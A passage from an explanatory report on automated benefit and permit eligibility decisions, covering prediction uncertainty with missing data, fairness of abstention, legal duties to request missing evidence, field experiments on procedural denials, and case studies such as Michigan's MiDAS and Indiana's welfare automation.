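where σ² is the variation that remains when the file is complete and V is the extra variation caused by the missing inputs. Say σ is 100, and a missing payslip adds a V of 240². A complete file then needs a range of about 165 either side of the estimate, and a file without a payslip needs about 430. A correction between the two is too generous to the first applicant and misleading about the second.

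Zaffran and colleagues' remedy is to hide the same information in past cases. To assess someone without a payslip, the system hides past applicants' payslip figures, estimates their incomes again, and measures how far off the new estimates are. In data on 28,855 trauma patients, this method brought the ranges closer to the 90% target for each pattern of missing information and made them narrower on average. The proof assumes that inputs are missing completely at random, which is doubtful for benefit applications.

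Calibrating separately for each combination of missing fields is also impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of fields and most have few or no past cases (*Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, 2025). In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) proved that, without further assumptions, any method that guarantees its ranges for every combination will usually give useless ranges for rare ones, such as "anywhere from zero upwards". In their simulations, however, an improved method produced ranges that contained the true value as often as intended, even when the chance of a field being missing depended on the missing value itself.

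Later work tries to drop the assumption. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) reweights past cases to account for why data are missing, so the method works only as well as the weights. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the system the pattern of missing fields as an input. It proves an exact guarantee for the group of applicants who lack a given field, such as a payslip, and an approximate guarantee for each group with the same full combination of missing fields.

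They tested this on predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 50 patterns of missing data. A comparison method that filled in the missing values was right 89% of the time on average, but fell below the 90% target on 27 patterns. Some patterns would fall slightly below by chance, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than the number of patterns that fell short. The shortfall averaged 4.9 percentage points for the comparison method and under 0.5 for the new one. Both methods gave ranges of about the same width. The remaining failures were mostly in patterns that were rare among the past cases.

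### Who gets referred, and who benefits

Abstention can also widen differences in accuracy between groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or got worse. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group went from 77% to 95%. On photographs labelled by hair colour, the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group fell.

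The models had learned shortcuts. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model reading X-rays can rely on the tube as a sign of the condition and miss untreated patients with high confidence. A confidence threshold filters out only low-confidence mistakes, so these remain. A benefits model could make the same kind of error if it learned that people with no payroll record have no income and was then used to assess a self-employed cleaner. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once they had trained the models to be similarly accurate for each, though this required knowing people's groups during training.

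Income data give a closer comparison to benefits. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) predicted whether people had high incomes. Letting a model abstain on 20% of cases raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. But the rate of wrong low-income predictions fell only for white men and rose for other groups. The gap in this rate between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points. Lenders and colleagues then had the system abstain when similar white men in the data had received better outcomes. This reduced the gap to 20 points, with accuracy at 80%. Their system can also reverse a prediction that looks both unfair and uncertain, which a benefits agency would need legal authority to do.

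Small groups pose a different problem because a model has fewer examples of them to learn from. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sorted another income dataset into groups of people with identical recorded characteristics. Of the non-white people, 37% were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A system that declines to decide when its confidence is low therefore tends to do so most often for minorities. Their classifier decides those cases using evidence from larger, overlapping groups. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but they tested it on the same data they used to build it, so the result is weak evidence about new applicants.

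Changing how a model measures confidence can help or hurt. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested this on three image-recognition models. On photographs of birds, a different confidence score cut the gap between overall coverage and the worst-served group's coverage from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6, but overall error rose by about two points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the worst group's error by 5 to 7 points, and for one model the original score with random noise added did at least as well. An agency gains little from a more even referral rate if referring people at random would have produced the same result.

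Models can abstain at similar rates for different groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models on school pupils' answers and found that they abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for each gender, though more often for older pupils than for younger ones.

In the UK, such a difference could be unlawful. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that an uncertainty threshold can be indirect discrimination because it sends some groups to a slower and less consistent process more often. An agency would have to explain why it had not recalibrated the model, set different thresholds for different groups, or shown officials the prediction with a warning.

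They reason from hypothetical cases about loans and reoffending, in which a person makes every decision and the system only shows or withholds the prediction. For the rent supplement, a referral might save an applicant from an automatic refusal, so a higher referral rate is not always a disadvantage. The city needs to compare waiting times and wrongful refusals between groups as well as referral rates.

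### Uncertainty that a document would remove

Two applicants can both have a p of 0.5 but need different treatment. One has not sent a payslip, and half of similar applicants earn less than 1,500. Her payslip would move p to nearly 0 or 1. The other is the mother whose son spends half of each week with his father, and no document can settle her case.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from the limits of a model's knowledge, and aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the world. Which kind an agency faces depends partly on the facts it has recorded. O'Neill and Costello give the example of 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the outcome being predicted. Collecting more such cases would only make it clearer that either answer is wrong for half of them. But if the records lack income, adding a payslip might show exactly which people have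 the outcome. In O'Neill and Costello's income data, half of all people belonged to groups in which neither answer fitted the evidence, and they suggest that the recorded variables may not be sufficient. An agency that finds many such groups should check whether its form omits a question.

Some programmes estimate whether a claimant will find work soon, which no document can prove either way. Sargeant and colleagues make the same point about reoffending, where the judge who receives the model's uncertain cases cannot find out what will happen either. Referring a case to an official is worthwhile only if the official can find out something new or has the authority to settle what the rule means.

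### Can a refusal rest on a prediction?

Suppose an applicant states an income of 1,380 but sends no payslip. The model estimates a 0.08 chance that she is eligible, because few people with her job and address have qualified. Under the cost rule, the agency would refuse her. Some philosophers and lawyers think no agency should refuse anyone on that basis.

Their standard example is a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody knows which one did not. Each prisoner has a 99% chance of being guilty, yet most people think convicting any one of them on that figure alone would be wrong, because it has no connection to what that prisoner did. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, sees a similar unease behind objections to algorithms in law. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms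 in court draw their authority from facts about populations, which conflicts with the law's commitment to individualised justice. On this view, 0.08 is a fact about other people with the applicant's job and address, and the city has learned nothing about her income.

Defenders of statistical evidence reply that all fact-finding is probabilistic. A clerk trusts a payslip because payslips have usually been accurate, though this one may be forged or cover an unusual month. Liu and Liang (2020) argue that so-called individualised evidence is at most stronger in degree than purely statistical evidence, which sometimes supports a conclusion better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) recounts the same argument in 1940s medicine, when doctors objected that every patient was unique. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that, if so, "the bottom falls out of the clinical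 approach as well as the statistical", since doctors also rely on experience with earlier patients. The philosopher Ross adds that rejecting statistics can be unjust too. When several companies might have caused an injury and no evidence can show which one did, insisting on individual proof leaves the victim without compensation.

Deciding which similar people to count is also difficult. The applicant may have a chance of 0.08 among people with her job and 0.30 among single parents of her age. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibration does not solve it, because a score's meaning for one person depends on the group used to check its calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) answers that one can choose a method that is calibrated for the groups of interest. This is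 useful advice for an agency, but somebody still has to decide which groups matter, and the applicant's result may depend on that decision.

The reply refutes the claim that statistics are never evidence, but it does less to justify refusing this applicant. Ross's argument concerns cases where individual evidence is unavailable, whereas one payslip can show the applicant's current income. If the city refuses everyone at 0.08, it turns away eight eligible people in every hundred, none of whom could have avoided refusal by filling in the form more carefully. The Federal Court's Robodebt ruling fits a middle position, since it did not rule out averaging when other evidence, such as a steady salary, links the average to the person.

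Using the prediction to choose the next step is easier to defend than using it to decide the application. A low probability of eligibility can justify checking an application more closely, and a high one can justify paying provisionally while the city waits for proof. If the probability is 0.08 and only a payslip is missing, the city should ask the applicant for it.

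## Asking the applicant for more information

An applicant who left out a payslip can often settle her case by sending it. But some eligible people never reply when asked, and many agencies then refuse them. Whether to ask therefore depends on what the answer could show and how many eligible people would be refused for not replying.

### When a question is worth asking

The value of a question is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after asking. If the value is positive, the agency should ask.

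Suppose an applicant has a 0.5 chance of being eligible. As before, the city assigns a loss of 10 to a wrongful refusal and 4 to a wrongful grant. Only her payslip can show whether she is eligible, so referring the case to an official would add to the loss without settling the question. Refusing her now has an expected loss of 5 and granting has an expected loss of 2, so the best immediate decision is to grant.

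Suppose that asking costs 0.3, which covers the city's message and the applicant's time, and that the city refuses everyone who does not reply. If 20% of eligible people fail to reply, the expected cost of asking is

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.3.

Asking for the payslip is then worth 2 − 1.3 = 0.7. If 40% of eligible people fail to reply, asking costs 2.3 and the city would do better to pay without the payslip. The two options cost the same when 34% fail to reply.

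The result also depends on how likely the applicant was to qualify in the first place:

| Chance of being eligible | Best immediate decision | Its expected cost | Value of asking if 20% fail to reply | Value of asking if 40% fail to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Refuse | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | Grant | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | Grant | 2.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.80 | Grant | 0.8 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

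Asking does the most harm to people who almost certainly qualify, because their answers can hardly improve the decision and they may lose the money if they don't reply. An agency that demands a document from every applicant routinely makes this mistake. Sometimes the law forbids payment without proof, so the only alternative to asking is to refuse immediately. For the applicant with a 0.5 probability of qualifying, refusal has an expected loss of 5, so asking is better unless more than 94% of eligible people would fail to reply.

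A wrongful refusal can cost an applicant more than the missed benefits. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, by Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, linked US food assistance records to credit reports and found that refusals for procedural reasons increased households' debts and late payments and lowered their credit scores.

### Choosing and ordering the questions

A question is useless if every possible answer leads to the same decision. But software has to test missing facts together, because two facts can jointly change a decision even when neither could alone. Take the council that requires 8 points for its housing list and awards up to 4 for medical need and 3 for waiting time. An applicant has 2 points for overcrowding, and her other two scores are unknown. Medical points alone could bring her only to 6, and waiting points alone only to 5, but together they could bring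 her to 9. A program that tested each gap separately and counted the other as zero would ask about neither and refuse her prematurely.

The council should start with the waiting time, which it can look up itself. If that gives her fewer than 2 points, even the maximum for medical need would leave her short, so she doesn't need to get a letter from her doctor.

Asking one question at a time works well on a website or by telephone, where the next question follows at once. By post, every extra round gives people another chance to drop out. Suppose an agency needs two documents and asks for them in separate letters. If 80% of eligible people reply to each letter they receive, only 64% will send both documents. A single letter asking for both would get replies from 80%, if the longer list put nobody off. A posted request should ask for everything that could still change the outcome, even though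 one reply might make another item unnecessary.

### Legal duties to ask

The UK Supreme Court's *Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015) concerned an Indian student who applied to extend his visa. He had to show that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 consecutive days. His bank statement covered only 22 days, though his balance never fell below £11,000 in that time. The UK Border Agency refused his application without asking about the other six days. Its application form was 43 pages long and did not mention the 28-day requirement, which applicants could find only by following links to the rules and guidance.

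On appeal he produced the missing statements, which showed more than £11,000 on each of the six days, but a statute barred the tribunal from considering evidence he had not sent with his application.

The student won in the Supreme Court because of the agency's own instructions to its caseworkers. Caseworkers first had to consider whether the application would fail even with the missing evidence. If so, they did not ask for it. Otherwise they had to request any evidence that probably existed, and give the applicant the benefit of the doubt if they were unsure whether it did. The student's statement was numbered sheet 64, so earlier sheets clearly existed. The instructions are close to the test for determinable cases, but cover only refusals.

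The UK Supreme Court held that an agency must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, even when the applicant has never heard of the policy. The ruling did not create a general duty to ask applicants for missing evidence, and the Home Office had already replaced the instructions at issue with a narrower rule in September 2012. But under the same principle, if a UK agency has published a policy of requesting missing evidence and its new software automatically refuses incomplete applications, those refusals are probably unlawful.

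In the Netherlands, under Article 4:5 of the General Administrative Law Act (Awb), an authority may decline to process an application that lacks necessary information only after giving the applicant time to supply it. Asking for the information pauses the authority's decision deadline, which is eight weeks in principle when no other statute sets one, according to KCBR, a Dutch government centre for policy and regulation. Gemeente Zandvoort (2025), a Dutch municipality, warns permit applicants on its integrity-screening form that it may ask for more information under this article.

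In France, article L114-5 of the code on relations between the public and the administration (CRPA) requires the authority to tell the applicant which legally required documents and information are missing, and to set a deadline for supplying them. For some applications, the authority's silence counts as acceptance after a set period. That period starts only when the authority has received the missing items.

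German law goes further by making the authority responsible for establishing the facts, under section 24 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG). The Bavarian counterpart, BayVwVfG's *Art. 24 Untersuchungsgrundsatz*, requires authorities to consider every circumstance relevant to the case, including those in the applicant's favour. BayVwVfG's *Art. 25 Beratung, Auskunft*, the counterpart to the federal section 25 on advice, directs authorities to prompt people to make or correct statements that they have obviously omitted or got wrong through oversight or ignorance. Where necessary, officials must also discuss with people, before they apply, which documents they will need.

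The federal section 24 also requires an authority that issues decisions automatically to take account of relevant facts the applicant provides that the automated process would not have found. A form with a free-text box that neither staff nor software reads would not meet this duty.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a similar duty to assist people who claim benefits. It must tell claimants what evidence their claims still need and which evidence it will try to get itself. It normally has to request a relevant record from a private organisation at least twice. For federal records, it must keep trying until it has them, or until it is reasonably certain that they don't exist or that further efforts would be futile. The duty ends when there is no reasonable possibility that the department's help would substantiate the claim.

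US immigration officers may now refuse an application without asking for missing evidence. If they do ask, the applicant has at most 12 weeks to respond and can't get an extension. The applicant must also send everything together, because officers treat a partial reply as a request to decide on the existing file.

### California's single list for building permits

A duty to ask does not stop an agency from asking again and again. A developer can supply one report, only to learn a month later that the city wants another. California's Permit Streamlining Act limits this. Each city or county must publish a checklist of what it requires, and California Government Code's *§ 65943* sets out what happens next:

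1. The agency has 30 calendar days to tell the applicant in writing whether the application is complete.
2. If it is incomplete, the agency must send an exhaustive list of the missing items and explain how to supply them. It may list only items from its checklist.
3. When the applicant resubmits, the agency has another 30 days to check the new material against that list. It can't add anything to the list.
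4. If the agency misses either deadline, the application counts as complete.
5. An applicant who still disagrees can appeal, and the application counts as complete if the agency does not decide the appeal within 60 days.

An agency can accept an application as complete without approving it. In a case before the Santa Barbara Superior Court, the city of Solvang had written in its letter accepting an application as complete that this "does not constitute project approval". Under California Government Code § 65944, once an agency has accepted an application as complete, it may not demand new information outside its list of requirements, but it can ask the applicant to clarify or correct what they have already submitted.

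The state's housing department (HCD) has been strict about the details. Its fact sheet *Portions of the Permit Streamlining Act* (2026) reports that the department told Berkeley that the 30 days include weekends and City Hall closures. It also told Beverly Hills not to call an application incomplete for lacking a zoning change request that was not on the city's checklist. A law passed in 2025 also requires cities and counties with more than 150,000 people to create an online portal where applicants can track their applications.

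The rule makes the agency bear the consequences of its own oversights. It also gives the agency a reason to put all the documents it might want on the checklist, which would burden applicants whose projects don't need them. A conditional checklist would avoid this by listing, for example, a tree survey only for sites with trees.

A rent supplement could work the same way. If the city did not ask for the payslip within 30 days, it would have to treat the application as complete and decide it on the stated income of 1,380.

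### AI checks for completeness

Software seems well suited to checking a file against a published list, but there is little public evidence of how well AI does this for agencies. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest system that has been tested, which helps applicants rather than agencies. It suggests answers for college application forms, drawing on students' documents and colleges' published policies. In tests, it answered 80% to 85% of the questions, and 92% of its citations were relevant. But the share of questions a system answers is a poor measure of whether it notices that a document is missing, because a system that guesses will answer more of them.

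A permit office would need to count how often the software overlooks a missing item and how often it lists an item unnecessarily. In California, the agency cannot ask for an overlooked item later. If the software lists an unnecessary item, the applicant has to resubmit and wait up to 30 more days.

Long files may produce more unnecessary requests. Models that were not using reasoning treated medical cases as less settled when the cases contained irrelevant text. Watanabe and colleagues found that this effect grew when they padded the cases to two and four times their original length. Even the padded cases were far shorter than a permit file. In the test of emergency cases described earlier, nearly a tenth of the AI agent's questions could not have changed the result. An agency can prevent many such questions by having ordinary code check each one against the rules before it is sent.

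### Experiments with interviews and deadlines

Missing paperwork and missed interviews can exclude more people than the eligibility rules do. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, examines SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. In Los Angeles County in 2018–19, officials denied 33.7% of applications over a missed interview and 8.3% over missing proof of income, but only 6.5% because the applicant was ineligible.

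The county usually scheduled interviews without asking applicants when they were free, and told them the time by post. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2022) tested an alternative on 64,711 applications. Three-quarters of the applicants, chosen at random, received a text or email with a number they could call for an interview whenever it suited them. The rest had only a scheduled interview, which the first group kept as a fallback.

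Within five days, officials had approved 27% of the applicants with the extra phone number and 14% of the others. After 30 days, they had approved 49% of the others, and the rate for applicants with the number was 6.2 percentage points higher. Some of the others caught up later by reapplying, but after five months the people with the number were still 2.8 points more likely to have received benefits at some point. Callers waited only two and a half minutes on average, so an agency that can't staff its phone line should expect a smaller effect.

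Abolishing the interview might not work as well. Giannella and colleagues cite earlier research in which removing the interview had no effect on approvals. This may be because caseworkers use the interview to fix mistakes that would otherwise lead to a refusal.

The time allowed for a reply matters too. People who receive SNAP must regularly prove that they still qualify, and San Francisco gave each of them an effectively random interview date during the month. Everyone's deadline was the end of the month, so people with late dates had only days to reschedule a missed interview, instead of weeks. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2020) compared 39,360 of these renewals and found that people with dates at the end of the month were about 10 percentage points less likely to renew than people with dates at the start (a relative drop of 22%).

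The interview date affected whether people renewed, so not everyone who failed to renew was ineligible. The people who lost benefits because of a late date were as needy as the average recipient. Most were back on the programme within weeks, but about a quarter stayed off for at least a year, which could cost them roughly $2,000 each. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Homonoff suggested giving everybody 30 days after their interview assignment to finish the paperwork. The deadline for sending a payslip could likewise run from the day the applicant receives the request.

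### Experiments with reminders

Reminders have smaller effects. *Nudging Towards Stability* (Gilmore, Lee and Loeb, 2025) studied 119,882 Massachusetts households that had to renew their food assistance or file an interim report. Some households got no texts. Others got one 44 days before the deadline, and a second 25 days before it if they had not yet sent the form. The texts raised the share who completed the process by 3 percentage points. They also reduced the share who lost benefits and soon re-enrolled by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 10% to 14%. A plain reminder did slightly better than one with links to information and a helpline number.

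*Navigating Medicaid* (Myerson, Espeseth and Dague, 2025) studied 62,465 people in Wisconsin whose health coverage was up for renewal. Each person was offered free help by either a text, which cost 9 cents, or a postcard, which cost 38 cents, and the results were the same for both. Adding a recorded phone call raised renewals by 1 percentage point and reduced coverage losses due to paperwork by 1.1 percentage points.

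Many of these messages never reached the right person, because at least 24% of the telephone numbers and 20% of the addresses no longer belonged to the people listed. Among those who received the call, coverage losses over paperwork fell by 1.8 percentage points. The call raised renewals by 7.9 points among tribal members, who had been especially likely to lose coverage this way. An agency that treats silence as a refusal to cooperate will often penalise people for its own outdated records.

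More messages do not always help. In a trial by the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, 7,468 Medicaid cases were already due to get three reminders. Extra texts and calls made no significant difference, and 91% renewed.

OES's *Decreasing Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) denials due to incomplete information* describes a trial of an easier way to send documents, involving 33,574 applicants in a large southern state. All were due to get reminder texts, and half got texts with a personal link to a page where they could upload photographs of their documents without a password. The link cut denials over incomplete information by 1.1 percentage points from 21.1%, but enrolment rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Some people who sent documents because of the link may have been ineligible. They still got a decision based on their eligibility, but the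 trial can't show how many eligible people the link helped.

Agencies can do more by checking existing records instead of asking the applicant. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that when several states improved their use of existing records to renew Medicaid automatically, denials over paperwork fell by more than 8 percentage points. The programmes differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that agencies should use reliable records first, then make any remaining request easy to answer, and add reminders as a low-cost supplement.

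### What a good request contains

Here is a request to the rent supplement applicant who forgot her payslip:

> We need your payslip for March before we can decide your application. The rent supplement depends on your monthly income, and you told us yours was 1,380. If you don't have the payslip, you can send a bank statement that shows your March wages, or a letter from your employer. If you can't get any of these, call us and we will look for another way to check. You can send a photo from your phone without a password, post us a copy, or bring it to any city office. Please reply by 14 May. If we don't hear from you by then, we may refuse your application. If we do, you can appeal or apply again. Call us if you need more time, an interpreter or any other help.

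The request names one document and one month. If it said only "Please provide further evidence of your circumstances", the applicant would have to guess what to send, just as the student filling in the visa form had to guess how many days his bank statements had to cover. Stating the reason for the request lets her correct a misunderstanding, for example if she changed jobs in March and has two payslips. The alternatives help people who are paid in cash or whose employer has closed.

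The letter should state the deadline and the consequence of missing it so that the applicant knows how urgent it is, and the city must then act as it said it would. The letter should also include a telephone number, because some people will have a problem that it doesn't cover. The designers of Australia's Robodebt scheme left the number off their letters. A request can also fail by asking for too much, as the UK's 14-page child benefit form did.

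Because contact details go out of date, the city should send the message in at least two ways, such as a letter and a text. A language model can translate or simplify the message, but the requested item, the deadline and the consequence of missing it should come from the city's rules, so that the model cannot add a requirement.

### Could guided questions help people cheat?

Specific questions can reveal which answers would help an applicant qualify. An applicant who learns that the income limit is 1,500 might report 1,480, and a worker who learns that benefits depend on having objected to a pay cut might claim to have done so.

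Eligibility rules are public, though, so hiding them mainly hurts people without an adviser. The visa student had the money but lost his case at first because he did not know what he had to prove. In Los Angeles, easier interviews raised approvals only among people whom Giannella and colleagues estimated to be eligible. This result is reassuring about the interviews but is weak evidence about whether applicants lied, because the researchers based their estimates on applicants' own reports.

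The risk that a question will prompt a false answer depends on whether the agency can check the answer. It is small for income, since a payslip or wage record will expose most false figures. It is larger when the agency needs to know whether a worker objected to a pay cut in an unrecorded conversation with a manager. The agency should then start with an open question, such as "What happened after you heard about the pay cut?" If the answer does not mention an objection, the agency can ask whether the worker raised the matter with anyone, and if so when and with whom. The employer can then confirm or dispute those details. If the agency stopped after the open question, it would catch a few liars, but it would also refuse honest workers who did object and did not realise that it mattered.

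## What to decide when no answer comes

By 15 May, a day after the deadline in the city's letter, the rent supplement applicant has not sent her payslip. The default outcome now determines who bears the loss if the decision is wrong. If the city refuses her and she was eligible, she goes without 200 a month, but if it pays her and she earned too much, taxpayers lose the money. Leaving the file open is also a decision, because she gets nothing in the meantime.

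### Five possible defaults

| Default | What the applicant gets | Who bears the cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse on the merits | A finding that she has not proved her income | The applicant, whether or not she was eligible |
| Close without prejudice | No finding, and the right to apply again | The applicant, who may lose her original application date |
| Decide on the existing evidence | Payment if the city believes her stated income of 1,380, refusal if it does not | Either side, depending on what is in the file |
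| Pay provisionally | 200 a month until the city checks her income | The city at first, then the applicant if it reclaims the money |
| Deem the application approved | The supplement, with no decision by anyone | The city or, for a permit, possibly the public |

Closing a file "without prejudice" means the closure does not count against a later application. This can leave an applicant worse off than a refusal would, because she may have nothing to appeal. She could also lose two months of payments if she first applied in March and has to start again in May. The city can avoid that loss by reopening the file with its original date when a missing payslip arrives late.

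For someone who already receives the supplement, the choice is between stopping and continuing the payments. Stopping them causes the immediate hardship that concerned the Supreme Court in *Goldberg*.

### What silence shows

An agency may receive no reply for many reasons. Some applicants know they earn too much to qualify. Others never got the letter, could not obtain the document, or sent it to an office that lost it. A missing reply is evidence of ineligibility only to the extent that replies are missing more often for ineligible applicants than for eligible ones.

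Suppose 1,000 people apply without a payslip and 700 of them are eligible. When the city writes to them, 30% of the eligible people and 60% of the ineligible people do not answer. This group contains 210 eligible and 180 ineligible people, so 54% of it is eligible. With the losses used earlier, 10 for a wrongful refusal and 4 for a wrongful grant, the total loss is 2,100 if the city refuses the whole group and 720 if it pays the whole group.

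In general, if q is the share of applicants who are eligible, and a and b are the shares of eligible and ineligible people who do not reply, then

P(eligible | silent) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

With these losses, refusing by default has the lower expected loss only when the probability that a silent applicant is eligible is below the earlier threshold of 0.29. For this to happen in the example, ineligible people would have to be about six times as likely as eligible people to stay silent.

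The values of a and b can change when an agency changes the default, and this weakness in the calculation matters a great deal for fraud control. Once people learn that the city pays anyone who ignores its letter, ineligible people have no reason to answer it, and more of them will apply. If another 1,000 applied and no ineligible applicant answered, the silent group would contain 210 eligible and 1,300 ineligible people. Paying them all would then cost 5,200, while refusing them all would still cost 2,100.

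### Michigan treated silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency treated a claimant's failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud, a much stronger conclusion than ineligibility. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), could issue fraud findings without a person reviewing them. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court ruling published on FindLaw, the software sent a questionnaire to claimants it had flagged for possible fraud. Failing to return it led to a fraud finding, as did choosing certain multiple-choice answers. One form asked people why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. A claimants' lawyer told Bridge Magazine that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" was automatically classed as fraudulent.

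The agency's own calculations created some of the suspicions. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged earnings, but over a quarter. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, was laid off partway through a quarter after earning $9,407.13, and he earned nothing in the rest of it. Averaging spread his earnings over all 13 weeks, at about $724 a week, including weeks when he was out of work. The agency told him that he owed nearly $13,000 and seized a tax refund of about $8,500, which it eventually returned.

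Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that a fraud finding became final if the claimant also failed to appeal within 30 days, even if the notice had never arrived. Many did not arrive, because the software reviewed claims going back to 2007 and the agency sent notices to old addresses. The penalty for fraud was four times the benefits in question, so a person who had received $1,000 and missed both messages could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest.

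The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS is 93%. It comes from a first review of some 22,000 cases, in which, as Michigan Public's *Unemployment agency official reassigned after thousands wrongly accused of fraud* (2017) reports, the state upheld only 1,462 fraud findings. The complete review gave a lower figure. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

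| How the agency first decided | Cases | Fraud findings later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 70%. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 93% is therefore not the share of people who owed nothing. Fraud requires intent, and an unreturned questionnaire is almost no evidence of intent. An innocent overpayment might justify asking for $1,000 back, but not $5,000.

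In 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and it settled a federal lawsuit the same year. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) lists the terms, which include matching wages to particular weeks, sending fraud decisions by post as well as email, and delaying collection while an appeal is pending. A separate class action concerned what *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (State of Michigan, 2022) describes as the wrongful seizure of pay, tax refunds and other assets. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved the class action settlement in January 2024, giving $20 million to about 3,000 people.

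Four other claimants sued the software contractors and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. In 2023 the appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors. It found that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and that no clearly established law required more. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. In 2019 the same court had let the case proceed on the allegation that MiDAS cut off benefits first and offered a hearing later.

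### Indiana called it failure to cooperate

Indiana denied benefits by default, often even to people who had replied. In 2007 the state hired IBM to help process applications and renewals for food assistance, cash aid for families (TANF) and Medicaid. Call centres and a website replaced caseworkers who had each looked after a set of families. Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that staff often assumed mistakes were the client's fault and treated them as a refusal to cooperate. The state could deny benefits over a single missing document.

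In Indiana, a document was often missing because the agency had not processed it. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had been lost. Some call centre workers were so far behind that they recommended refusals to make their work look on time. The refusal letters did not specify the mistake. The Indiana Supreme Court later addressed this defect in *Perdue v. Gargano*. One woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she had called to explain.

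Indiana halted the rollout in January 2009, when it had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties. This let Wu and Meyer compare the automated counties with the others, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. They measured how enrolment changed in each group and attributed the difference to the new system. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. This assumption is supported by the 18 years before the rollout, when food assistance moved almost in parallel in the two groups. Wu and Meyer left out the state's two most populous counties because these differed too much from the rest.

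One year after automation, enrolment was lower than it would otherwise have been by:

- 15% in food assistance;
- 24% in TANF;
- 4% in Medicaid.

New enrolments fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, so the gap between them came mostly from people leaving. TANF families had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. At each renewal, the system could again lose a document or record a failure to cooperate. Indiana ended the contract in December 2009, but six years after the rollout Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower.

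A strict default is harder to defend for people who already receive a benefit than for people applying for the first time. Some economists argue that paperwork is useful because it deters people who don't much need a benefit. Wu and Meyer found some support for this among new applicants, since the people the system deterred were less needy than average. At renewal, however, the people who dropped out were needier, with lower incomes, less education and more disability.

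### Medicaid renewals since 2023

During the pandemic, US states kept people on Medicaid without the usual renewals. They began checking eligibility again in spring 2023, a process called the unwinding. By September 2024, more than 25 million people had lost coverage, or 31% of those whose renewals were complete, according to the *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker* from KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF estimated that 70% of the losses up to February 2024 were procedural (reported in Fortune, 2024). Some of these people probably were ineligible, or had found insurance through a job and ignored the letter, but the figures don't include a count of them.

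The practice has continued in ordinary renewals. CMS's *May 2026* (2026), a snapshot by the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, gives the results for the 5.7 million people due for renewal that month in Medicaid and the related children's programme:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Renewed from data the state already had | 48% |
| Renewed after returning a form | 20% |
| Removed for procedural reasons | 15% |
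| Found ineligible from a form | 5% |
| Still pending at the end of the month | 13% |

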